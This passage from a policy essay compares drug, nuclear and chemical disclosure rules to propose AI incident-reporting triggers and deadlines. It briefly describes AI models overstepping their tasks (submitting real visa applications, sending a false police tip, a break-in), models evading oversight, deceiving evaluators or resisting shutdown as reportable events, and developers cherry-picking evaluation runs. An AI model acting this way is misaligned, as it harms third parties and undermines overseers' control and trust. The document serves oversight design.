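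Biopure settled in 2006 without admitting or denying the allegations. It accepted a court order not to break the antifraud rules again and had to hire an outside consultant to review its disclosures. Its general counsel, Jane Kober, paid a $40,000 penalty. Moore paid $120,000 the following year, according to the SEC (2007). The two penalties totaled less than half a percent of the money Biopure raised while hiding the hold.

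### Doubts that fall short of a hold

The FDA often criticises a trial without stopping it. Investors want to know about these criticisms too, but a company has much more freedom to omit them, as the Second Circuit's decision in *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig., AG Funds, L.P. v. Sanofi* (2016) shows.

The case, also known as Tongue v. Sanofi, was about Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug. The FDA prefers double-blind trials, in which neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting which drug, so that their hopes can't influence the results. Lemtrada was hard to test this way because patients took it in two annual courses, while the usual drugs required daily or weekly doses. The FDA started objecting to the trial design in 2002 and was still calling it a major concern in 2011. However, it had said in 2007 that it might accept the design if the drug had an extremely large effect, and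 it allowed the final trials to go ahead.

In 2011, Sanofi bought Genzyme, which owned the drug Lemtrada, and paid partly in contingent value rights. These securities would pay $1 each if the FDA approved Lemtrada by March 31, 2014, and more if the drug sold well. In a document filed before the deal closed, Genzyme estimated a 90% chance of approval by that date but did not mention the FDA's criticism. In November 2013, before a public meeting about the drug, the FDA released its reviewers' objections and its past correspondence with the companies. The rights fell from $2.00 to $0.77. The FDA rejected Lemtrada the next month and approved it in November 2014, too late for the $1 payment.

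Investors sued and lost. The court relied on Omnicare, in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it omits facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. But a company need not mention every fact that counts against its opinion. Lemtrada's effect had been large, so Genzyme's optimism was consistent with what the FDA had said it might accept. The court also thought sophisticated investors would expect a drug company and the FDA to disagree about trial design. Both the FDA's preference for double-blind trials and the companies' decision not to use them were public.

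The judges accepted that the FDA's comments would have interested the investors and might have led them to act differently, but this was not enough for the investors' claim to succeed. Biopure could not use the same argument, because the FDA had stopped the trial the company was promoting.

### Reports that don't yet prove anything

The earliest signs of danger are often a few reports from patients or doctors. Between 1999 and 2004, Matrixx Initiatives received reports that its cold remedy Zicam might have caused some users to lose their sense of smell, according to The New York Times. Investors calculated that Zicam accounted for about 70% of Matrixx's sales, so even a modest chance that it was harmful threatened most of the business. The company nevertheless told investors in 2003 that it was "poised for growth". When a television programme reported the possible link in February 2004, the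 shares fell from $13.05 to $9.94 in a day.

Matrixx argued that adverse event reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. It said companies would otherwise have to flood the market with unreliable information (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*).

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people use a nasal spray, and one of them would be expected to lose the sense of smell in that period even without it. If three do, that is triple the expected number. But three or more cases would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%. The rule would therefore have let the company hide the reports, even though many users would stop buying the spray if they heard about them.

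The Supreme Court rejected the argument 9–0 in March 2011 and let the investors' suit go ahead, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. The Court did not require companies to disclose every complaint. Mondaq's *In Matrixx Initiatives Inc v Siracusano the United States Supreme Court reaffirms* explains that the existence of reports alone is not enough and that "something more" is needed, which can come from the reports' source, content and context.

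Matrixx had publicly called the link suggested by the reports "completely unfounded and misleading", according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*. In 2009, while the case was still in the courts, the FDA warned people not to use the products and Matrixx recalled them.

### Sarepta's missing death

Biopure and Matrixx each depended on one product. Disclosure requirements are less clear when a problem with one of a company's products may affect another. Sarepta Therapeutics faced this uncertainty in July 2025. Two teenage boys had died of liver failure that year after receiving Elevidys, the gene therapy Sarepta sold for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A 51-year-old man then died of liver failure in a trial of SRP-9004, an experimental Sarepta therapy for a different muscle disease.

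Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) says that the company told the FDA on June 20 that the man's condition was life-threatening and on July 3 that he had died. The company also informed doctors and the leaders of patient groups. On July 16, it announced a restructuring to investors, with 500 job cuts, but did not mention the man's death. It also announced a stronger warning about liver injury for Elevidys and an end to most of its work on the other disease, including SRP-9004.

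Sarepta's shares rose about 20% the next day, from $18.38 to $21.97. That evening the trade publication BioCentury reported the death, and on Friday the shares opened at $17.00, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Third gene therapy death sends Sarepta shares lower*. By midday they were down more than 33%.

Sarepta's chief executive, Douglas Ingram, said the company left out the death because it was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand", according to Fierce Biotech's *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death*. He argued that SRP-9004 was a different therapy from Elevidys, with a different dose and manufacturing process, and that Sarepta had decided to drop it for other reasons. He also said that companies normally wait for all the data before discussing trial results, and that Sarepta did not have them yet. An analyst at the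 investment bank Baird called the death "highly material". Other analysts pointed out that both therapies use the same modified virus to carry genes into the body.

The fall in the share price suggests that investors cared, but it exaggerates their reaction to the death itself. FDA commissioner Martin Makary said the same day that he was "taking a hard look" at whether Elevidys should stay on the market, which seems to have pushed the shares down further. The FDA also asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta did so, and the agency put the company's trials for the other disease on hold and withdrew a designation it had granted for the underlying technology, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025).

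The FDA knew the patient was in danger four weeks before investors did. The system is meant to work this way, so that a regulator can protect other patients without waiting for a company to decide what is material. But people who bought Sarepta shares on July 17 lacked information that the company, the FDA and a number of doctors already had.

### The FDA starts publishing rejections

The FDA has recently let investors read some of what it tells companies. According to the agency, in July 2025 it published more than 200 complete response letters sent between 2020 and 2024 about products it later approved, and in September it released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also said it would publish future letters promptly.

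*FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that the FDA removes trade secrets and much of the manufacturing detail from the rejection letters it publishes, but usually leaves in more about clinical problems. It also leaves in the company's name. The policy was partly meant to make companies tell investors more, since earlier research had found that their announcements left out most of the FDA's concerns. Debevoise advised companies to assume that any rejection letter would become public and to write their announcements accordingly. Under this policy, investors could have read Biopure's July 2003 rejection letter soon after it arrived, which would have made the company's cheerful press release pointless.

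In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to warn companies before publishing a complete response letter and to let them suggest redactions. The agency paused prompt publication that month, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the disclosures still appeared to be suspended in November.

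The FDA's legal basis for publishing letters about unapproved drugs is in dispute. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing them breaks the agency's own confidentiality rules, according to *Expert*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA has asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the safety and efficacy problems in these letters. It also plans a new rule on releasing them, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

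The FDA does not appear to have begun publishing clinical hold letters. Its disclosure policy covers only applications to sell a drug, which come after the trials. The agency published a transparency roadmap in October 2026. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) lists rejection letters, labelling and inspection records among the priorities, but does not mention holds by name. A hold is more urgent than a rejection because people may still be taking the drug in other trials. Investors also depend more on the company's own account for holds than for any other FDA decision.

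### What AI developers could borrow

The simplest practice for AI to copy would be prompt notice when safety concerns stop a release. A rule could require a developer that halts a model after an evaluation finds dangerous capabilities to tell a regulator within 7 days of receiving the result, and to tell investors soon afterwards if the model mattered to the business. The notice could name the type of danger without describing the test in detail. Starting the deadline when the result arrives, as the FDA does for deaths in trials, would stop the developer from delaying the report while it debates what the result means.

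The rule would need a definition of a halt. A clinical hold is an order from outside the company, with a date and written reasons. A developer that stops its own release could say it had only postponed the model to improve it, or it could avoid setting a release date. To address this, the developer could choose in advance a test result that would stop the release. It would then have to report reaching that result, whatever it decided to do next.

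Before a drug trial starts, the company writes a protocol that names the endpoints, which are the outcomes used to judge whether the drug works, such as how many patients are alive after two years. The trial fails if the drug does not improve the main endpoint by more than chance could plausibly explain. If the company did not have to choose the main endpoint in advance, it could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, a useless drug would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result.

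AI developers have the opposite temptation, because they would usually prefer to find no danger. Suppose novices in an uplift study attempt ten tasks, and the model raises their success rate by 40 percentage points on one task but does not affect the other nine, so the average uplift is 4 points. A developer that chose its measure after seeing the results could report the average, even if the one task was the hardest step in making a weapon. If the developer had to file its tasks, group sizes and threshold for concern before testing, an outsider could check whether it had followed the plan.

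Fixed endpoints should not excuse a company from reporting surprises. Under the FDA's rules, when death is part of a trial's endpoint, the company normally reports deaths as its protocol describes rather than urgently. But if a patient dies from an unexpected allergic reaction that the drug seems to have caused, the company must report the death urgently. An AI developer that was testing its model for biological weapons knowledge and found it trying to copy itself could have the same duty to report urgently.

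Many large drug trials also have a data monitoring board, a group of outside experts who review the results during the trial. They can see which patients are getting the drug, while the company and the doctors usually can't. If the drug is clearly doing harm, or is working so well that it would be wrong to deny it to the other patients, they can recommend stopping early. The company normally makes the final decision, but a recommendation to stop would be hard to ignore.

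An AI developer could give a similar board its full test results, from before and after adding safeguards, and ask it to recommend whether to release the model. Board members could examine details too dangerous to publish. The board would be less useful if the developer could replace members it disagreed with or overrule them without telling anyone. A rule could require the developer to inform the regulator whenever it released a model against the board's advice. Like the monitoring boards for drugs, this board would advise the company rather than inform investors, so the developer would still have to decide what to tell the market.

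### One drug, one use and one regulator

Other parts of the system depend on features of drugs that AI models lack. A drug company usually applies to sell one unchanging product for one disease, such as Lemtrada for multiple sclerosis, so it can choose a few endpoints and recruit the right patients. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help with laboratory work, and no single endpoint covers all its uses. Its developer can also change it after release, so a test result may soon be out of date.

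AI investors may also care less about a bad result than biotech investors do. Biopure had no replacement for Hemopure, but an AI developer that abandons one model can sell another a few months later. Its shareholders might lose very little even if the abandoned model had been extremely dangerous. A bad result would matter more to them if it also applied to models already on sale. The developer might then argue, as Sarepta did, that the abandoned model was a different product made in a different way. If both models came from the same base model, this would probably not convince investors, just as Sarepta's argument did not convince analysts who knew that its two therapies used the same virus.

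The biggest difference is that a drug needs the FDA's approval before it goes on sale in the United States, while developers can release an AI model without any regulator's approval, though the European Commission can order one off the market. Because the FDA makes a decision on every drug, it produces a written record that the company does not control. The SEC could prove what Biopure knew because FDA staff had put their objections in letters. Sanofi won partly because the FDA had published its standard for trials years earlier, so investors could judge Lemtrada's trials against it. There is no agreed standard for AI uplift studies, and in the United States the developer usually designs the test, decides whether the model passed and writes the only account of the result.

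## The case for fixed triggers and deadlines, as at nuclear plants

When a protection system shuts down a running nuclear reactor in the United States, the operator has four hours to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator must report the shutdown even if the cause was trivial and investors would not care. A federal rule lists the events that count and sets a deadline for each, so the company has little discretion over whether to report.

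Many people who want AI developers to report incidents also want the authorities to make these decisions for AI. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" class as civilian nuclear power, aviation and some biological research, and calls for a legal duty to report incidents after a model's release.

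The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj also thinks AI companies can learn from nuclear plants, but he says they could regulate themselves, as nuclear operators did. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, 2026), he calls government regulation essential but argues that the companies should not wait for it. He says they are hostages of one another, because one reckless company puts pressure on the rest to follow.

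### The bill in Congress

In their September explainer for Reuters, Merken and Scarcella mentioned a federal bill on dangerous AI behaviour that its sponsor had called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". They did not name it, but the description fits the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on June 25. Moran described his bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The House sent the bill, H.R. 9477, to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page listed one sponsor and no amendments.

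Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would have seven days to report a listed incident once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one had happened. The list includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown, and attempts to steal a model's weights that had a credible chance of success. Developers would have to report these incidents even if nobody was harmed.

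The list also includes capabilities, so a developer would have to report that its model could materially help people make biological weapons or attack important infrastructure, on a scale that could pose serious risks to the public. If a test six months after release found that a model gave this kind of help, the seven-day deadline could start, even though California's and New York's laws don't require the developer to publish the result.

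A near miss would also count if luck alone prevented a serious danger. Suppose an AI agent obtained working passwords for a water company's control system, but the company happened to change them before the agent could use them. The developer would have to report this because its own safeguards had not stopped the agent. The Commerce Department could add triggers by rulemaking.

The maximum fine would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million.

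In return, the bill offers developers a lot of protection. The public could not request the reports, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer in court. Governments could use the information to prevent or respond to a danger, but not to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Plaintiffs could still sue over a reported incident if they found the facts independently.

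Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain why a legislator might accept that bargain. They reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable for them. People are less willing to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. This is why NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, while the airlines' regulator remains separate and keeps its own powers. Moran's bill would instead put the reporting duty and the protection into one system, so officials might learn of a serious weakness but be unable to use the report to make the developer fix it, unless they could show that they were preventing a danger.

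Congress has other options. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has a 72-hour deadline and four triggers, three of which apply even if no harm has occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would instead set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. PYMNTS reported that Moran thinks a separate bill on reporting is more likely to pass than a broad one.

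### What nuclear plants must report

Moran's bill still leaves a good deal to judgement, since a developer would have to decide whether a model could "materially" help someone make a weapon. The nuclear rules also contain some vague words, but most of their triggers are things that control room staff can observe.

The NRC introduced the rules in February 1980, eleven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators had to report 12 types of event within an hour, because the agency's ability to make timely decisions depended heavily on how quickly operators reported events. Amendments in 1983, 1992 and 2000 separated emergencies from lesser events and gave the lesser events deadlines of one, four or eight hours, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*.

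| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from its licence conditions to protect the public |
| 4 hours | A protection system shuts down a running reactor; the operator starts a shutdown that its licence requires; the operator plans a press release about a safety matter or notifies another government agency |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is in seriously poor condition; the plant is in a state that its safety analysis did not cover and that makes it significantly less safe; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working |
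| 60 days | The operator sends a written report on the cause, the possible consequences and the repairs |

The first three deadlines come from section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations. The operator must phone the agency's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, and keep the line open if the NRC asks. The operator cannot wait to call until it knows the cause. Section 50.73 then requires a written report for most of these events and for some that did not require a call. The report must also mention earlier events of the same kind at the plant, which makes it harder to present a recurring problem as a one-off.

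Part 21 of the NRC's regulations also requires suppliers to report defects. If a manufacturer finds a defect in a valve that could create a substantial safety hazard, it must evaluate the defect, normally within 60 days. Once a responsible officer learns of a reportable defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. The warning can then reach every plant that bought the valve before one fails.

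The NRC posts most event notifications on its website, usually by the next working day, and later publishes the written reports. Investors, neighbours and journalists can therefore read about a reactor shutdown at about the same time, whether or not the utility considers it material. The NRC withholds information that would help someone attack a plant.

### One broken insulator

On January 30, 2012, an insulator broke outside the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois, disconnecting one of the three phases, or live wires, that carried power from the grid. Reactor 2 shut down automatically from full power. The plant's sensors should have switched its safety equipment to emergency diesel generators, but they did not detect the loss of a single phase. The equipment stayed connected to the faulty supply for about eight minutes, until operators worked out what was wrong and disconnected the supply, and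 the generators then started.

Exelon, which ran the plant, declared an "unusual event", the lowest of the NRC's four emergency classes. It then had to notify the agency within an hour, and the agency put the notification online. Exelon's written report at the end of March described how the sensors had failed to detect the fault. The NRC had warned other operators by then, and in July it ordered them all to explain whether their plants could detect the same problem.

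A materiality rule would probably not have produced any of these documents. Exelon owned many reactors, and a short shutdown at one would hardly have affected its value. The fault mattered because other plants might have had the same blind spot, and Exelon's shareholders had little reason to care about that.

### How the NRC rates what it finds

NRC inspectors also look for problems, partly by checking the operators' reports. When they find an operator's failing, the agency gives it a colour according to how much it raised the risk of an accident. For most problems with reactor equipment, green means the failing raised the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million. White goes up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red means anything worse. Staff use other criteria for failings whose risk they cannot easily express as a probability, such as poor emergency planning.

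The operator can contest a colour rating, but the NRC makes the final decision and publishes it. A plant with worse ratings gets more inspections. An AI regulator could not copy the NRC's numbers, because nobody has a model of AI accidents good enough to show how much a given failing raises the chance of one. It could still use a simpler scale, such as rating failings by whether none, one or all of the safeguards against a particular danger had failed.

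### The plan to require fewer reports

In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the NRC to abolish all the requirements for non-emergency notifications. The agency declined, but in 2021 the commissioners told staff to start work on a narrower rule. Staff proposed to remove six of the requirements, revise the guidance on two others and let operators report some events without using the emergency telephone system.

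The NRC reasoned that some events were not important to safety, did not need a prompt response or would reach the agency anyway through its other processes. The savings would be modest. The agency estimated that the industry's running costs would fall by about $4 million over the period studied, before discounting. That is roughly $42,000 for each of about 95 reactors. The NRC itself would save about $5 million, while some state and local governments would pay slightly more to replace the notifications they rely on.

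The agency expected the final rule to take effect in 2026. On July 1 of that year, the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades, but it did not mention event notifications in the announcement.

The proposal weakens the case for long lists, since even an experienced regulator required reports it did not need. But the NRC could identify those reports only because it had collected them for about four decades. An AI regulator would have no such record at first, which is a reason to start with a broad list and remove whatever proves useless.

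The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns against that approach, arguing that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early signs of danger. Engineers may well hesitate to share a puzzling result if their lawyers might have to report it to the government. That is a reason to write triggers precisely enough that people know when they apply, and to keep a voluntary channel for everything else. It is a weaker reason to exclude near misses altogether, because they may show a recurring weakness before it causes harm.

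### What utilities tell their investors

Utilities must also tell investors about the risk of an accident, but they mostly describe what it could cost the company. Southern Company, whose subsidiary operates eight reactors in Alabama and Georgia, says in its annual reports that a nuclear accident could harm people and the environment and result in large costs. It also warns that a major accident at another company's plant could lead the NRC to restrict Southern's plants. It does not estimate how likely either is.

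The reports are much more specific about money because of the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that limits the industry's liability for an accident. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of every reactor in the country have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, with a limit of about $25 million per reactor a year. Together with the insurance, this provides about $16.3 billion. Alabama Power, a Southern subsidiary that owns two reactors, could therefore owe about $332 million for an accident at another company's plant.

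Separate policies cover damage to the plants themselves. Southern's subsidiaries buy up to $1.5 billion of primary cover, plus additional cover for larger losses, from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together. Southern tells investors that this insurance might not be enough and that uninsured losses could be material.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a similar liability cap to encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards, with a federal body certifying those that do. The paper also notes that a cap limits what a company must pay but not how much harm it can do. A cap would therefore make the investor's test even weaker for catastrophes and give the government more reason to require its own reports.

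A shared pool might be more helpful, because if OpenAI had to help pay for a disaster that Google caused, it would want to know about Google's near misses, and its investors might too. AI companies would then be hostages of one another much more directly than Bhardwaj describes.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

A list of triggers is useful only if the company looks for the listed problems and reports them honestly. FirstEnergy did neither at Davis-Besse, its nuclear plant in Ohio.

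In August 2001, the NRC asked operators about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the reactor's next refueling shutdown, and assured the agency that earlier inspections had found no such problem. But boric acid deposits from the cooling water had kept workers from seeing much of the lid. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision.

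In March 2002, workers discovered that acid leaking through a crack had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's lid. Only the stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was still holding in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

The NRC rated the failure red, and the reactor stayed shut for two years. In 2005, the agency proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest ever, and the company paid it. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary also admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two people of deceiving the agency and acquitted a third.

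Shareholders also sued FirstEnergy, which agreed in 2004 to pay $89.9 million to settle their claims, more than twice what the government collected. Those claims also covered the company's accounts and its part in the August 2003 blackout, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was for Davis-Besse.

The NRC's list already covered serious damage to a main safety barrier. But the deadline could not start until somebody found the damage, and FirstEnergy had not cleaned the lid well enough to find it. The written record did make the company easier to punish, because prosecutors could compare its specific claims to the NRC about its inspections with what its employees knew.

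### Chosen earthquakes at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric misled its regulator in a way that AI developers could copy more easily. Its Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, had been idle since 2011. To get approval from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority to restart two reactors, the company had to estimate how strongly an earthquake might shake them. A lower estimate would make the plant look safer and could reduce the strengthening it needed.

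For each type of earthquake, the company was supposed to simulate 20 random ground motions and use the one closest to the average. In January 2026, it admitted that it may have cheated in two ways. In some cases, staff had generated many batches of 20 and picked the batch they wanted. In others, they chose a motion first and then selected 19 others to make it look average. The regulator suspended its review of the plant.

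Choosing among several batches can change the result a lot. Suppose staff generated ten batches and always used the one with the weakest shaking. On average, only about 9% of batches not chosen this way would give a result that low. An AI developer could similarly run an evaluation ten times and report the run in which its model looked least dangerous.

No list of reportable events would have revealed the problem, because nothing had happened at the plant. The regulator began to investigate after a tip in February 2025. A system of fixed triggers therefore also needs protection for whistleblowers and a rule that companies keep all their test results, so that inspectors can see the ones they did not report.

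### A list for AI

Federal agencies have already defined some events that an AI list might include. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to do this.

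Soon afterwards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines a near miss and recommends that developers keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. It treats attacks by outsiders separately, so a model that breaks a rule because someone tricked it would not normally count as a control incident.

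The word "significant" still gives the company room to decide that an incident was too small. A list modelled on the nuclear rules would use triggers that are easier to check, such as these:

| AI trigger | First report | Closest nuclear trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts on an outside computer system without permission | 4 hours | An uncontrolled release of radioactivity, on the original 1980 list |
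| Staff stop a model because it is acting outside its task | 4 hours | A protection system shuts down a running reactor |
| Model weights turn up outside approved storage | 4 hours | A main safety barrier is in seriously poor condition |
| The developer finds that a safeguard on a model in use was not working | 8 hours | A fault could have stopped a safety system from working |
| A test result crosses a threshold that the developer filed in advance | 7 days | The plant is in a state that its safety analysis did not cover |
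| The developer plans to announce a safety problem or tell another authority | 4 hours | The same |

A written report within 60 days would explain the cause. Cloud providers and outside testers could have a duty to report flaws, as nuclear suppliers do, so that a flaw in widely used monitoring software would not stay known to only one customer. The regulator could promptly publish short notices that leave out details that would help an attacker.

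The first trigger would cover both the visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face, without any argument about deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The second needs more care because companies run huge numbers of AI agents, and monitoring software may block some of their actions all the time. If every block required a telephone call, the regulator would soon have the NRC's problem of too many reports, on a much larger scale. The developer could report routine blocks as monthly totals and call only when a person had to step in.

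The deadline's starting point also matters. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The company might have met a seven-day deadline that began on discovery, even though the police complained of a delay of about two months. But a company cannot meet a deadline that starts with the event if it does not know the event has happened. A better solution is to require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals, much as nuclear operators must regularly test their safety equipment.

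Some evidence suggests that developers do not search enough for incidents on their own. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, other developers quickly found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A fixed list can cover more surprises if it names the ways control fails, whatever the cause. Reactor shutdowns were already on the NRC's list, so the NRC heard about a broken insulator at Byron without anyone having to foresee that fault. Critics object that an AI model may do something nobody thought to include. California's list did miss the Hugging Face hack, but mainly because most of its triggers depend on severe harm.

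The nuclear rules also require a report when a plant is in a condition that its safety analysis did not cover. This works because every plant has a long document setting out which faults it can withstand. The closest thing in AI is the list, required by the European code, of conditions under which a developer's case for releasing a model would fail. A regulator could require a report whenever one of those conditions occurred, or whenever a model did something dangerous that the developer's document did not cover. The developer would have to decide what counts as dangerous in the second case, so a list of triggers cannot completely remove the need for judgement.

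Someone also has to keep the list of triggers up to date. The NRC amended its rules only three times in their first 20 years, and its latest proposal has taken most of a decade. That pace would be far too slow for AI. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department add triggers without a new law, but an ordinary rulemaking often takes more than a year. By then, developers may have replaced their models several times. The department could shorten the delay by issuing temporary triggers that expire unless it confirms them.

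A quicker process would still not cover everyone who can cause an incident. Each nuclear plant has a licensed operator who is legally required to report incidents by telephone. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device. The developer of such a model might never learn what it had done on other people's computers, and whoever released the worm would be unlikely to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting that does not depend on the developers.

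## The case for reporting findings before anything happens, as with chemicals

Most of the nuclear deadlines start when something goes wrong at a plant. A dangerous-capability evaluation can reveal a serious danger while everything is working normally. In the uplift study described earlier, nobody got hurt and no system failed, but the developer learned something about its model that the authorities don't know. Supporters of a rule like the one for chemicals think the duty to report should begin when a developer learns of such a danger.

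They can also argue that AI may not produce small accidents that warn of larger ones. The NRC learned about a fault in other reactors from one broken insulator at Byron. But somebody who uses a model to make a pathogen may give no warning, so a test result could be the only early sign. Moran's bill already partly reflects this view, because its list of reportable incidents includes dangerous capabilities.

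### Results from before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want the law to require developers to give approved government bodies their test results from before and after safeguards are added, even if the results are reassuring. Developers would also have to test how easily an attacker could get round the safeguards. Government testers would get access to the version without safeguards, which outside evaluators have rarely been able to examine.

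The researchers illustrated the idea with a chemistry test on four models that are now long out of date. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions to estimate each model's dangerous knowledge, and 39 open-ended questions to see whether it would answer dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% for knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but knew much less. An official who saw only the refusal results would have missed that o1's weights needed more protection than Claude's or Gemini's.

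The right response to these results depended on the cut-off for dangerous knowledge. If 60% was too much, OpenAI needed better safeguards before offering GPT-4o to anyone. If the limit was 80%, all four models might have been acceptable.

Bowen and colleagues argue for testing a model's refusals even if its lack of dangerous knowledge is already a good argument that it is safe, because a more capable successor may rely on the same safeguards. They accept that building a version that refuses nothing creates something worth stealing, and recommend strict limits on who can use it.

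They propose what a report should contain but set no deadline for disclosing a bad result found between reports. Chemical law has had such a deadline for almost fifty years.

### What a chemical company must report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which took effect on January 1, 1977, applies to any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. The company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) explains how the agency reads those words, but is not binding.

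A company counts as having information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it. Employees are also personally responsible for reporting, unless the company has a procedure for passing on their findings. Under that procedure, the company must tell them in writing whether it informed the EPA and, if it didn't, that they have a right to do so.

A substantial risk is one of "considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The company is not allowed to weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. For the worst effects, such as cancer, birth defects and death, likelihood hardly matters, because the EPA treats the chemical's presence on the market as enough evidence of exposure. Under the investor's test, by contrast, a small enough probability can make even a terrible outcome immaterial.

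The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, but it should reliably link the effect to the chemical. Early results from an unfinished study can count, and so can a single case of cancer if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical. According to the EPA's question-and-answer page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a company should not hold back an animal study because it doubts that the result applies to people.

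The same page gives reporting thresholds for some common tests. One is for the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a study. If the LD50 of a swallowed chemical is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result. Between 50 and 500, the decision depends on how much people are or could be exposed to the chemical. Above 500, the result is not reportable.

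Since 2003, "immediately" has meant within 30 calendar days, up from 15 working days. But in an emergency, such as a dangerous spill, the company should report by telephone as soon as it knows. It doesn't have to report what the EPA already knows, or results that only confirm a well-established effect.

The public can read most of this. If a company doesn't claim confidentiality, its report goes onto ChemView, the EPA's public database. A company that does must usually justify the claim and supply a public version. It generally cannot keep health and safety studies secret, though it can protect details that would reveal how it makes the chemical.

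### DuPont's blood tests

DuPont used PFOA, also called C-8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. On March 20, 1981, PFOA's manufacturer, 3M, sent the EPA a substantial-risk report about eye defects in the fetuses of rats exposed to the chemical. 3M told DuPont the same day.

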